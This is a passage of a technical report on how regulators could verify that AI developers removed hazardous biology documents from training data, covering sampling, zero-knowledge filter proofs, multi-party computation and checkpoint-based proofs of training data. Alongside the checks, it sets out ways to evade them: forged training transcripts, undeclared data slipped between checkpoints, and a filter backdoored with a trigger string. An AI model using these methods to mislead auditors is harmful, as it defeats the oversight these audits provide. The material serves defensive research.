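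The drawback is that a developer who removed a paper might be unable to prove that it was gone, because a review that quotes it at length could match the paper's text. Translations and thorough paraphrases would still go undetected.

### How many documents to open

Even with better matching, a verifier can only ask about documents it already has. The developer in the example says it removed everything useful for making biological weapons, which includes papers that no regulator has listed. To test that claim, the verifier can open documents at random and read them.

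Suppose a fraction f of the documents is hazardous. A random document is harmless with probability 1 − f, and k random documents are all harmless with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of finding at least one hazardous document is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)^k.

Solving for the sample size gives k = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f). For a 95% chance and a small f, this is about 3/f.

If 1% of the documents are hazardous, 459 random samples give a 99% chance of finding at least one. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues use almost the same figure in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* to check whether a storage company still has a customer's file. If the company has corrupted 1% of the file's blocks, checking 460 random blocks will reveal the corruption with more than 99% probability. The number of samples needed rises as the bad fraction shrinks, and hardly depends on the size of the file.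 In the running example, the bad fraction is tiny.

| Hazardous documents among 10 billion | Fraction | Samples for a 95% chance | Samples for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 10 million | 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,600 |
| 1 million | 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 46,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | about 300,000 | about 460,000 |

The corpus could therefore still contain tens of millions of hazardous documents even if an auditor opens 459 documents and finds nothing wrong. Ateniese and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their setting, where spot checks cannot detect damage to very small parts of a file.

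Sending 300,000 documents with their inclusion proofs is easy because they total about 1.5 gigabytes, but reading them at three minutes each would take 15,000 hours, or more than seven years for one full-time inspector. The formula also assumes that the inspector recognises every hazardous document. If the inspector spots only half of them, f is effectively halved and the sample must be twice as large. A classifier could read faster, but if the developer used the same classifier as its filter, it will miss any hazardous documents that the filter let through.

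A developer could also make hazardous documents harder to find by joining them together. If it merged 100,000 papers into 1,000 long files, the verifier would need about 30 million samples for a 95% chance of opening one. The verifier can prevent this by requiring the developer to commit to pieces of equal length instead of whole documents.

### Searching the whole corpus

The verifier could search all 10 billion documents for suspicious ones instead of drawing a random sample. Few developers would send their whole corpus to an outsider, so the search would probably have to take place in a secure facility. The verifier would first recompute the root from the files provided there. If it matched the published root, the verifier would know that the files were the committed dataset and not a cleaned-up copy.

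Suppose their search program catches 90% of hazardous documents and wrongly flags one harmless document in 1,000. It would flag about 10 million documents, of which 90,000 would be hazardous. That is too many to read, but because almost 1% of the flagged documents are hazardous, reading about 335 of them at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one hazardous document. Without the search, they would have to read nearly 900 times as many for the same chance.

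The search works only if the program can recognise some of what the filter missed. If the missed documents are in a language the program can't read, it will flag none of them. A uniform sample avoids this weakness because every document has the same chance of selection, although somebody must still be able to read the selected documents. It therefore makes sense to take a modest uniform sample as well as searching.

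Courts have already arranged inspections of this kind. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that a federal magistrate judge in California adopted a protocol for examining OpenAI's training data in a copyright case against the company. The protocol called for a secure room and a computer with no connection to the internet or other networks. Futurism reported that the room was at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, and that the company had never let an outside party view the data. Such inspections can be slow and contentious. In The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI July 9 2026* (2026), news publishers suing OpenAI asked the court to award them lawyers' fees, partly for the time their lawyers and experts had spent reviewing training and output material in what they called the "Sandbox".

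Uniform sampling and a full search both require someone outside the company to read real documents. With uniform sampling, the verifier sees only the documents it opens, but a random sample of 300,000 could include private archives and users' conversations. In a secure facility, inspectors could search everything, but rules could stop them from taking any text away. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) discusses a similar problem with confidential training records, and suggests that the verifying body either examine them secretly in-house or use outside verifiers who are legally bound to secrecy. Inspectors looking for hazardous biology would also need permission to handle whatever they found.

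The public would not see these documents and would have to trust the inspectors. The inspectors could at least sign a report that includes the root, so everyone would know which dataset they had examined.

### What the hashing costs

At about four bytes per token, the example corpus of 10 trillion tokens is roughly 40 terabytes of text. Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed one terabyte in 800 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors. At that rate, 40 terabytes would take just under nine hours. A developer with 40 such machines could finish in under 15 minutes.

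This is an estimate, because the researchers hashed a single file in one-gigabyte pieces, while the corpus has 10 billion small documents. Reading from disk was the main bottleneck in their test, so the time may depend more on the developer's storage than on the hash function. Building the tree adds about 10 billion more short hashes, and storing all the hashes takes about 640 gigabytes. The developer also has to keep the exact text, since it can't open a document it has deleted or altered. None of this would be a serious expense for a company that can afford to train on 10 trillion tokens.

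### The dataset and the training run

*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), a proposal for valuing training data, makes the stronger claim that the root binds the trainer to "the exact dataset used". A root alone binds the developer only to the dataset it committed to, because the hash calculation doesn't involve the model. The proposal therefore adds a chained record of training.

Chan and colleagues want developers to license data from a public trust, which would check separately that a developer trained on the trust's data and that it used no other data. A root fixes the dataset that the verifier uses in these checks, but it doesn't prove either point.

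More elaborate proofs can also leave open whether the committed dataset is authentic. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) describes proofs about a model in relation to a committed dataset, but excludes attacks in which the developer freely chooses or forges that dataset. It relies on trusted sources, outside authentication or additional proofs to establish the dataset's authenticity.

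A developer could make hazardous documents harder to find by committing to documents it never uses. If it added 90 billion harmless documents to the list and skipped them in training, the 100,000 hazardous ones would make up one document in a million instead of one in 100,000. The verifier would then need about 3 million samples instead of 300,000.

It would be simpler to leave the hazardous documents off the list and train on them anyway, as in the earlier example of the separate folder. The root would be genuine and the timestamp correct, and neither a random sample nor a search of the whole committed corpus would reveal anything wrong.

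## Can a developer prove the filter ran while keeping data and criteria secret?

The developer could run the declared filter on the committed documents and give a verifier a zero-knowledge proof of the result, without revealing the text.

### Two statements a developer could prove

Let F(d) be the score that the filter gives to document d, and let t be the threshold at which it starts rejecting documents. The developer could prove either of these:

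- **All-pass statement:** every document d in the dataset with root R has F(d) < t.
- **Exact-output statement:** the dataset with root R contains exactly those documents from the raw dataset with root R₀ that have F(d) < t.

For the all-pass statement, the public inputs are R, t, the number of documents and the filter. The secret inputs are the documents and any random numbers that the developer added before hashing. If the statement is true, the dataset contains no document that the filter would reject. Hazard removal requires nothing more, so the proof doesn't cover the documents that the developer removed.

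The exact-output statement adds R₀ to the public inputs and the whole raw dataset to the secret ones. The proof goes through the raw documents in order. For each document, it shows either that the score is at least t, or that the score is below t and the document is the next one in the filtered dataset. It counts the documents in the second case, and the final count must equal the size of the filtered dataset.

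This would expose a developer that deleted documents for undeclared reasons, for example because they criticised the company. It would also let a verifier check claims about how much data was removed, such as OpenAI's statement that it cut several biology datasets by about half. But the developer also chooses the raw dataset, so it could delete the documents that criticise it before committing to R₀.

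Developers also remove duplicates, strip formatting and convert text to tokens, which makes the exact-output statement harder to prove. Balan and colleagues suggest proving each decision of an AI-based filter and combining the proofs into one. They also describe a proposal that uses zero-knowledge proofs for filtering, sorting and joining tables, but it leaves out the conversions a particular model needs.

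A developer can avoid most of this work by proving the all-pass statement about the final tokens, in the form the training program reads. The earlier steps then need no proof, because the final tokens pass the filter regardless of how they were produced.

### A proof for a keyword list

To prove that a program ran correctly, the developer first has to turn the program into equations. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a common way to do this. The developer fills a grid with whole numbers and proves that the grid obeys a set of constraints. Each constraint requires that two cells are equal, that the cells in a row appear in a given table, or that the cells in a row satisfy a polynomial equation. All arithmetic is modulo a large prime p.

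Suppose the filter rejects every document that contains a word from a list. Each word has a number, and the listed words have the numbers k1 to km. For each document, the proof would work like this:

1. It includes an inclusion proof for the document under the root R.
2. For each word w in the document, it computes P(w) = (w − k1)(w − k2)…(w − km) mod p. This is zero only if w is on the list.
3. The developer supplies a number v for which P(w) · v = 1 mod p. Such a number exists for every value of P(w) except zero, so it proves that w is not on the list.

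With p = 11 and a list containing words 3 and 7, word 5 gives P(5) = (5 − 3)(5 − 7) = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. The developer can supply v = 8, because 7 · 8 = 56 = 5 · 11 + 1. Word 7 gives P(7) = 0, so the developer can't supply a valid v, because no number times zero is 1.

A list of 1,000 words would need about 1,000 multiplications for every word in the document. It takes less computation to sort the list and show that each document word falls between two neighbouring entries, as in the earlier non-inclusion proof.

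Hashing might then take more computation than the filter itself. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) estimates that the common hash function SHA-256 takes about 7,500 constraints per 64-byte block, and assumes one graphics processor (GPU) can prove a million constraints per second. At those rates, hashing a 4,000-byte document inside a proof takes about half a second. The 10 billion documents in the example corpus would take about 160 GPU-years, or two months on 1,024 GPUs. By the same estimates, Poseidon, a hash function designed for such proofs, needs less than 1% as many constraints per hash.

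### A proof for a neural classifier

A neural classifier multiplies the numbers that represent a text by large tables of weights, layer after layer, and applies simple nonlinear functions in between. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, developed a way to prove such calculations for language models. With the document kept secret, a proof for a filter could go as follows:

1. The developer converts the classifier's weights to whole numbers and commits to them once.
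2. The proof shows that the document's tokens belong to the dataset with root R.
3. It shows that each multiplication of tables is correct, using sumcheck, a protocol that reduces a claim about an enormous sum to a check at one random point.
4. It handles each nonlinear function by looking up the result in a public table.
5. It shows that each layer's output is the next layer's input.
6. It shows that t − 1 − F(d) lies between 0 and some fixed limit. If the score were t or more, the result would be negative, which in arithmetic modulo p becomes a huge number outside that range.

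Using whole numbers changes the scores slightly. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues found that image classifiers lost up to 11.3 percentage points of accuracy when every division rounded down. They fixed this by rounding to the nearest whole number. To prove that b is a/c rounded this way, the developer shows that 2a + c = 2c·b + r for some r with 0 ≤ r < 2c. For 7/2, the left side is 16, so b = 4 and r = 0.

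A document close to the threshold might still pass the whole-number classifier and fail the original. The developer should therefore declare the whole-number version as its filter and use that version on the data. It must also declare how the filter divides long documents. Otherwise the developer could cut a hazardous paper into fragments that each look harmless.

The closest thing to a working example is the copyright audit that Waiwitlikhit and colleagues ran with their system, ZkAudit. They proved that the features extracted from each of 1,020 training photographs of flowers were unlike those of a copyright holder's picture. This is an all-pass statement that uses similarity instead of a hazard score. The audit cost $108, or about 10 cents per image.

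At that price, checking 10 billion documents would cost about $1 billion and checking 300,000 would cost about $30,000, though a text classifier's costs would differ. Checking a ZkAudit proof takes about 10 milliseconds. ZkAudit hides the model's weights but reveals its architecture, meaning the number, size and type of its layers. It also doesn't protect against manipulated data, so it would not catch a hazardous document reworded to get past the filter.

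### Sampling documents inside the proof

The verifier could save most of the cost by choosing a random sample. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose this in their design, published in June 2026, as one of several claims that a developer could commit to before training. They have estimated costs for the design but have not built it. Their data-content attestation works like this:

1. Before training, the developer publishes one hash that covers the dataset's root, the initial weights, the training specification and a list of claims. The list includes the hash of a public classifier and the largest share of documents that it may flag.
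2. The auditor picks random positions in the dataset.
3. The developer feeds the documents at those positions into the proof and shows that they belong to the committed dataset.
4. The proof runs the classifier on each document and counts how many it flags.
5. A statistical bound turns the share flagged in the sample into an upper limit for the whole dataset.

The auditor never sees the documents, so the sample can include private archives and users' conversations.

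For the last step, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality. If the classifier flags a share q of k random documents, the chance that the true share is at least q + ε is no more than

e^(−2kε²).

Setting this to 5% gives k = ln(20) / (2ε²), or about 1.5/ε². A margin of one percentage point therefore requires 14,979 documents. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues used the same number of samples for a 1% margin in another ZkAudit test, which estimated where an item ranked in a film recommender. That test cost $10.59, and a version with 600 samples and a 5% margin cost $0.42.

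The margin is much too wide for the running example. Limiting the flagged share to one in 100,000 would require an ε of 0.00001 and about 15 billion samples, more than the 10 billion documents in the corpus. The spot-check formula from the previous section needs only 300,000 samples, as long as none is flagged.

| Documents sampled, none flagged | Upper limit from Hoeffding's inequality | Upper limit from the spot-check formula |
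|---|---|---|
| 600 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 14,979 | 1% | 0.02% |
| 300,000 | 0.22% (22 million documents) | 0.001% (100,000 documents) |

Both limits hold with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality is weaker because it covers any share, including shares near 50%, where random samples vary most. If a developer ran its filter on every document, the same filter should flag none of the documents that remain. The developer can therefore claim a share of zero, which a single flagged document in the sample would refute.

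Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that filtering claims need denser sampling than claims about computing power. A developer that secretly trains for longer leaves other evidence, such as extra traffic between its machines, but a hazardous document inside the committed dataset does not.

Even a proof that covered all 10 billion documents would miss whatever the filter misses. It would reveal the 100,000 hazardous documents only if somebody had added them after the filter ran and the filter could recognise them. Human inspectors are much slower, but they might notice something the filter missed.

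### Proving proportions in the training data

*Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2023) examines how a developer could prove what share of its training data has a certain property, such as the proportion of people in the data who are women. It compares inferring that share from the model with proving it cryptographically.

To check a claim by inference, the verifier trains many small models on data with different proportions, and trains a classifier to recognise the proportion from a model's first layer of weights. The researchers set the method to accept 5% of false claims. On census data, it accepted every true claim that the share of women was 0% or 100%, but only 12% to 15% of true claims when the claimed share was between 40% and 70%.

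This result may not carry over to a claim that a dataset has no hazardous documents. That is also a claim of 0%, but the closest alternative in the experiment was 10%, which is 10,000 times the share of hazardous documents in the running example. Developers could also cheat by altering the first layer. In tests on a network of scientific citations, every altered model passed until the researchers trained their classifier to resist this.

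The cryptographic version uses secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs. The developer splits each number x in its data into two random-looking shares, x1 and x2, with x = x1 + x2 modulo a fixed number Q. It sends one share to each of two servers, so neither can read the data alone. Together, the servers count the records with the property and then train the model on the same data.

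The servers exchanged only about 0.01 gigabytes for counting, compared with between 229 and 1,438 gigabytes for training small models this way. The counting figure doesn't apply to filtering, because the records already had labels for the property. To check a filter, the servers would have to run a classifier on every document.

The method also relies on the two servers following the protocol and not pooling their shares. Duddu and colleagues show that the developer can't act as one of the servers in this more efficient version of the protocol. The result is a single bit, also split into two shares, so the developer could turn "fail" into "pass" by flipping its share.

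### When the filter itself is secret

A developer or government may not want to publish its filter. A list of terms detailed enough to catch weapons research would partly be a guide to that research, and anyone who has the classifier can reword a document until it passes.

The developer could commit to the filter and prove the all-pass statement with the filter as a secret input, but the proof would not show that the filter does anything. With an empty keyword list, or a classifier that gives every document a score of zero, the proof would be valid for any dataset. With the exact-output statement, the verifier would notice that the filter had removed nothing, but the developer could add junk to the raw dataset for the filter to remove.

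Someone the verifier trusts therefore has to examine the filter and confirm that it matches the commitment. An inspector could read a keyword list in an afternoon. If the filter is a neural network, the inspector would have to test it, because its weights are much harder to interpret.

The protocol by Liang and colleagues is meant for testing a finished language model, but the same order of steps would work for a filter. The developer commits to the model's weights, the auditor then chooses the test texts, and the developer proves how the committed model performs on them. A developer that committed to its filter first couldn't adapt it to the test. If the filter caught all of 300 hazardous documents drawn at random from a regulator's collection, the regulator could be 95% confident that the filter misses less than 1% of documents of that kind.

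The developer sees the test documents, so the regulator couldn't safely reuse them on a later filter. A dishonest developer could also train the classifier to let through any document that contains a certain string of characters, and then put that string in the hazardous papers it wants to keep. The regulator's test documents wouldn't contain the string, so the filter would pass the test.

The regulator could avoid this by training the classifier itself. If it gives the classifier to the developer, the developer can prove the all-pass statement, but it can also look for hazardous documents that get through. If the regulator keeps the classifier secret, the developer can't produce the proof without the weights. The two would then need secure multi-party computation, with the regulator supplying the classifier and the developer supplying the documents. The computation should reveal only the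 total number of flagged documents, since a developer that learned which ones failed could work out what the filter looks for.

| Arrangement | Who knows the filter | Whom the verifier must trust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public classifier | Everyone | Nobody beyond the proof system | Anyone can reword documents until they pass |
| Secret filter with an inspector's certificate | Developer and inspector | The inspector | The filter may contain a hidden exception |
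| Secure multi-party computation | Regulator only | The servers, in the cheaper versions | Heavy communication between the parties |

The cost of the multi-party version is unclear. Protocols that tolerate cheating participants are much more expensive than the one that Duddu and colleagues ran. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that training even an eight-layer image network under such a protocol could take up to 5 petabytes of communication, at a cost of $450,000. Running a classifier takes less work per document than training one, but it would have to run on 10 billion documents. The computation would also have to hash the documents to show that they came from the committed dataset.

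For a claim made to the public, a public classifier is probably the best choice. Outsiders can test it and report what it misses, and keeping it secret from them wouldn't stop the developer from rewording documents to get past it. If the architecture is the only secret, a regulator could check the proof privately and issue a certificate, as Balan and colleagues suggest.

### What it would cost to prove every score

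Liang and colleagues report that proving the main operations of a model with 1.3 billion weights reading 512 tokens takes 41 seconds on one A100 GPU. If a classifier of about that size takes the same time, a 1,000-token document needs two proofs, or 82 seconds, and the whole corpus would take more than 25,000 GPU-years. At the $2 per GPU-hour that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume, this would cost about $450 million. They put the budget for training a model with 405 billion weights at about $100 million.

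A sample of 300,000 documents would take about 285 prover-days and cost about $14,000. With 1,024 GPUs, the developer could finish in seven hours. These figures leave out the time to hash the documents inside the proof and to commit to the classifier's weights.

Proving time falls more slowly than the classifier's size. Liang and colleagues' smallest model had 125 million weights, about a tenth as many as their models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion, but proving still took 15.7 seconds. With that model, the corpus would take about 10,000 prover-years and the sample about 109 prover-days. Much of the proving time goes to attention, the part of the model that compares every token with every other token, and that time depends on the length of the text as well as the size of the model. In the larger models, one step of attention, called softmax, took 56% to 64% of the proving time.

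For the same reason, proving many documents in one batch may not save much time. A batch can share work that depends only on the weights, but each document needs its own attention calculation. In those models, multiplying by the weights took only 4 to 6 of the total 41 to 59 seconds. Liang and colleagues tested only one text at a time, so the actual saving is unknown.

Using a classifier without attention would help more. The simplest kind gives each word a fixed weight and adds up the weights, so a proof involves little more than one table lookup per word. That would take about as much computation as the keyword list, though such a crude filter would probably make more mistakes.

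A two-stage filter could reserve the better classifier for the documents that need it. Suppose the declared filter passes every document without a listed keyword and sends the rest to the large classifier. If 1% of documents contain a keyword, the classifier proofs take about 260 prover-years instead of more than 25,000. Hashing adds another 160, for a total of about 420 prover-years, or about $7 million and five months on 1,024 GPUs. This is a rough estimate for a system that nobody has built, but it suggests that a developer could afford to prove the all-pass statement for a whole corpus if it designed the filter with the proof in mind.

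*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) tests zero-knowledge audits of software that uses AI. It recommends full proofs for audits on request, where the parties want to trust only the cryptography and keep evidence that others can check later. It instead recommends sampling for large, continuous streams of data, and trusted execution environments where the parties are willing to trust the hardware.

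## Can saved checkpoints show which data trained a model?

The methods so far prove facts about a dataset, but the developer could still have trained its model on something else. To link the dataset to the model, the developer can keep a training transcript: the data, the order in which the training program read it, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved during training. A verifier can then check whether training on the declared data would turn each checkpoint into the next.

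### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced this kind of check, mainly to settle who had trained a model. A thief can copy the final weights, but only the real owner should be able to show how training produced them.

The trainer saves a checkpoint every k steps, along with the settings, a list of the examples used in each step, and hashes of those examples. The verifier then does the following:

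1. It checks that the first checkpoint looks like random starting weights, or comes from a model with its own proof.
2. It measures how far the weights moved between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints.
3. For each pass through the data, it picks the few largest moves. It loads the checkpoint before each one and repeats the k steps with the listed examples.
4. It accepts the move if the result is within a distance δ of the next saved checkpoint.

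The verifier concentrates on the largest weight changes between checkpoints. Honest training tends to change the weights gradually, while a forger who wants to save work will probably have to make a big jump somewhere.

The tolerance δ is necessary because a GPU doesn't always give the same result for the same calculation. Rounding depends on the order in which the chip adds numbers, and that order can vary. Jia and colleagues measured the effect on a small image classifier. When they repeated one training step, the error in the weights was about 0.1% of the distance between two independently trained models. When they repeated the whole run, with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order, the error was about 95% of that distance. So the checkpoints have to be close enough together that repeating the training between them produces only small errors, and δ has to be larger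 than those errors but well below the distance between unrelated models.

### Forged transcripts

Forgers can exploit the tolerance. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) produced false transcripts that passed the checks and took far less computing than earlier forgeries. They also showed that a forger who knows how the verifier chooses which moves to repeat can steer that choice. They concluded that nobody can prove such a scheme secure without a better theory of how training works. For instance, nobody yet knows whether someone who has the final weights could find a different path to them that takes less computing.

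A developer that lies about its data has an advantage over a thief because it has a genuine transcript to start from. It could take a batch (the documents used in one training step) that contains hazardous documents and swap in a harmless one that changes the weights in nearly the same way. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that more than one checkpoint can fall within the verifier's tolerance. If the replacement passed verification, the developer would have apparent proof that it never trained on documents it had used.

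*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) tested published methods for making such replacements on networks with up to 5.7 million weights. Replacing every example in a batch usually produced an error at least 10,000 times larger than hardware noise. With bfloat16, a less precise number format, the error was still about 100 times larger. A verifier that matched its tolerance to the noise would have caught these forgeries.

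Replacing one example in a batch of 100 was harder to detect. With bfloat16, the error was sometimes about the size of the noise. In the running example, each batch has 10,000 documents, and if hazardous documents were scattered at random, each would usually be the only one in its batch. So the replacement a dishonest developer would most want to make is probably among the hardest to detect.

Choosing the tolerance is also difficult. When Suliman and colleagues repeated the calculation for one small image model, the noise was about 10⁻⁸ on the same GPU and about 10⁻⁷ on a different type. Low-precision formats made the noise up to 1,000 times larger. A verifier that sets δ too low will reject honest developers who used different hardware, and one that sets it too high could accept forgeries. If the hardware and software are identical, the verifier can switch off the source of the noise and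 demand an exact match, but this didn't work across two types of GPU.

### Requirements for a proof of training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) shifted the question from who trained a model to which data the developer used. It defines a proof of training data as any protocol that lets a developer convince a verifier that a particular dataset produced a given set of weights. With high probability, the verifier must accept a truthful transcript and reject any transcript that names a different dataset.

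Proof-of-learning only has to defeat a forger who spends less on computing than honest training would cost. A proof of training data has to withstand any forgery that is computationally feasible, because a company with something to hide might gladly pay for a second training run. Choi and colleagues divide the task into two conditions:

- **Uniqueness:** the developer can't find a second dataset that would honestly lead to the same final weights.
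- **Faithfulness:** if the checkpoints could not have come from the declared data, the verifier can detect this.

Without rules about how the starting weights are chosen, checkpoints can't prove that only one training history could have produced the model. The developer could claim that its supposedly random starting weights happened to be identical to the finished model's weights.

Choi and colleagues have no protocol that provably meets their definition, and offer a set of tests instead. They accept that any practical check will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in only a few documents.

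### A seed made from the data

For uniqueness, Choi and colleagues take away the developer's freedom to choose the starting weights and the data order. Training programs normally derive both from a seed, a number that a generator expands into a long random-looking sequence. Here the developer must compute the seed from the dataset:

s = H(H(d1) ‖ H(d2) ‖ … ‖ H(dn) ‖ r).

H is a hash function, d1 to dn are the documents, and r is a 32-bit number that the developer picks so it can run several experiments on the same data. Public generators turn s into the starting weights and the order of the documents. The developer leaves the last documents in this order out of training, and the verifier later uses them for comparison.

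Changing a comma in one document changes the seed, which gives unrelated starting weights and an unrelated training order. The developer can no longer choose the order, so it can't sort a clean dataset to imitate a training order. It also can't design documents that push the weights in a chosen direction, because it doesn't know what the weights will be when training reaches those documents. If the checkpoints match the seed, the developer must have fixed the dataset before the first training step, even if no one recorded the date.

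A developer could still try many values of r, hoping that a clean dataset would lead to the weights of a model trained on hazardous data. Choi and colleagues argue that finding such a value is practically impossible. The units in a layer of a neural network can swap places without changing what the network computes, so every trained model has a vast number of equivalents with the same weights in different positions. A layer of 1,000 units has 1,000! possible arrangements, or about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷. A random starting point is equally likely to lead to any of them, so it has almost no chance of reaching the required one. The argument is informal and has exceptions, such as simple linear models, in which every starting point leads to nearly the same weights.

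### The memorisation score

The seed shows which order the developer should have used. To test whether it did, Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. Let L(d, W) be the loss of a model with weights W on document d. For a language model, this is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to each token, so a lower loss means a better prediction. The memorisation score is

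M(d, W) = (average loss on the held-out documents) − L(d, W).

If the developer says it used document d between checkpoints Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ, the verifier calculates the jump in this score:

Δ(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁).

Suppose the developer says that it trained on documents A and B between checkpoints 7 and 8, but it actually skipped B.

| | Loss at checkpoint 7 | Loss at checkpoint 8 | Memorisation score | Jump |
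|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out average | 3.10 | 3.06 | – | – |
| Document A | 3.20 | 3.05 | −0.10, then 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Document B | 2.90 | 2.86 | 0.20, then 0.20 | 0 |

The model improved by 0.04 on text in general, and subtracting each document's loss from the held-out average removes this improvement from the scores. Document B scores higher at both checkpoints because its text is easy to predict, but only document A's score jumps between them.

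Real jumps vary a lot between documents, so the verifier has to look at many. To check the order, it finds the median jump at checkpoint 8 for documents drawn from the whole training set. It then counts how many of the documents supposedly used just before checkpoint 8 have a larger jump. If the declared order is false, each of these documents has a 50% chance of being above the median, and the chance that at least 70 out of 100 are is about 1 in 25,000.

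Kuditipudi and colleagues had to look for traces of the training order in finished models, where such traces are much fainter. A verifier with checkpoints can measure the effect of data soon after the model trains on it, and can use the previous checkpoint as a nearly ideal reference model.

### An upper limit on skipped data

The same jumps give a limit on how much declared data the developer skipped. The verifier chooses a threshold so that, say, 10% of the held-out documents have jumps below it. Skipped documents should behave like held-out ones, so about 10% of them will also be below the threshold. Documents that the developer did use will rarely be that low. If the developer skipped a fraction κ of the documents in a segment (the stretch of training between two checkpoints), the share of the segment's documents below the threshold should be at least κ times the held-out share. Therefore

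κ ≤ λ = (share of the segment's documents below the threshold) / (share of held-out documents below it).

Suppose the verifier samples 1,000 documents from a segment and finds four below the threshold. Then λ = 0.004 / 0.10 = 0.04, so the developer skipped at most about 4% of the segment. If the developer had skipped half the segment, about 50 of the 500 skipped documents and two of the others would be below the threshold, and λ would be 0.52. Because λ is only an upper limit, a high value doesn't prove that the developer skipped anything, and the verifier would re-run the segment to find out.

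### Experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia

Choi and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved 18 checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps. On average, the memorisation score for each part of the data was highest at the checkpoint right after the model had trained on it, and then gradually fell. They found the same pattern in published checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. The pattern was clearer in larger models. It weakened near the end of training, when each step changes the weights less. By then it was hard to detect in a small sample of documents for the smallest model, but still clear for the largest.

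The tests take little computing because the verifier needs only about 1% of the documents in each segment. It calculates each document's loss at two checkpoints, plus one loss for each document in two comparison samples of the same size, which makes four losses per sampled document. Calculating a loss takes about a third of the computing needed to train on the document, so the total is 4 × 1% / 3, or about 1.3% of the computing used for training. For a $100 million training run, the tests would cost about $1.3 million, plus the cost of any segments the verifier re-runs.

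Choi and colleagues then simulated four ways to cheat:

| Method of cheating | What the checks found |
|---|---|
| Joining two training runs and hiding the early part of the second | A sudden jump in the weights, and no memory of the documents supposedly used before the join |
| Disguising the jump with invented checkpoints, made by blending two real ones | No memorisation of the declared documents |
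| Skipping 5%, 50% or 95% of the declared data | Higher values of λ than in an honest run |
| Adding undeclared data to one segment | Nothing in the memorisation tests, but an unusually large change in the weights and a mismatch on re-running |

The test for skipped data worked less well on the smallest Pythia model, where λ was too high to be useful even when the developer had skipped nothing. On the model with 1 billion weights, λ was only about 0.05 for an honest run even with 5,000 steps between checkpoints, so developers wouldn't have to save checkpoints very often.

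### Skipped data and added data

To check a hazard filter, a verifier needs to know whether the developer added undeclared data. Memorisation tests can't detect this, because the verifier can only score documents it has. If a developer trains on its whole declared dataset and also on a hidden folder of hazardous papers, the declared documents will still show the expected jumps. *Training Witnesses* notes that a valid pattern of memorisation does not rule out additional data. Checking the seed doesn't help either, because the developer can compute it from the clean dataset, use the correct starting weights and data order, and insert the hidden papers between the declared documents.

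The verifier therefore has to both look for unusual changes in the weights and re-run segments. In the GPT-2 experiment, these checks revealed when 50% more web text, or 5% computer code, had been added to a single segment. In the smallest Pythia model, Choi and colleagues added about 3% more text to one segment. Re-running exposed the addition, but they reported a visible spike in the weight changes only when the altered segment was in the middle of training.

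These additions are large compared with the hidden data in the running example. Suppose the developer saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divides the training run into 1,000 segments of 10 million documents each. If the developer scatters 100,000 hazardous documents evenly, each segment contains about 100 of them, or 0.001%. This share is about 3,000 times smaller than the smallest addition in the experiments. Any segment the verifier picked would contain hazardous documents, but the verifier might be unable to distinguish their effect from hardware noise.

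If the developer instead packs the hazardous documents into ten consecutive steps, they make up about 1% of one segment. Their effect on that segment should be easier to measure, but a verifier that re-runs ten random segments has only a 1% chance of choosing it. The change in the weights might reveal that segment, though 1% is also a smaller share than any Choi and colleagues tried.

A developer could make the weight changes look more normal by skipping one declared document for every hidden one it adds. The test for skipped data would limit such swaps, but not tightly enough. With a λ of 0.04, the developer could have swapped out up to 400,000 of the 10 million documents in a segment.

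Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their defences would not detect a modest amount of data added to a small number of segments. They say the method can't yet detect copyright violations or find backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a developer can train into a model with little data. The method could help expose a developer that secretly trained on a large extra corpus, but it can't verify a claim to have removed one document in 100,000.

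### Tests from 2026

*OVIG* includes a test on a larger model, Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion weights. The test simulates a dishonest company that fine-tunes the model for a customer. At each step, the company adds a second update, computed from an undeclared batch, to the normal one. The undeclared batches are meant to change the model's answers on 100 chosen examples. This succeeded on 86% of them, both with no checks and when the company had to pass a memorisation test based on the one by Choi and colleagues.

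The distance check from proof-of-learning stopped every attempt when the verifier repeated one step at a time. But longer stretches accumulate more noise, so the check needs a wider tolerance, and 31% of the attempts succeeded when checkpoints were 400 steps apart. The segments in the GPT-2 experiment were 1,000 steps long.

The comparison somewhat favoured the cheat, because the researchers picked examples on which the model was least certain of its answer. They also tested each check separately, whereas Choi and colleagues combine memorisation tests with re-running. Even so, the comparison confirms on a larger model that memorisation tests do little to stop undeclared data.

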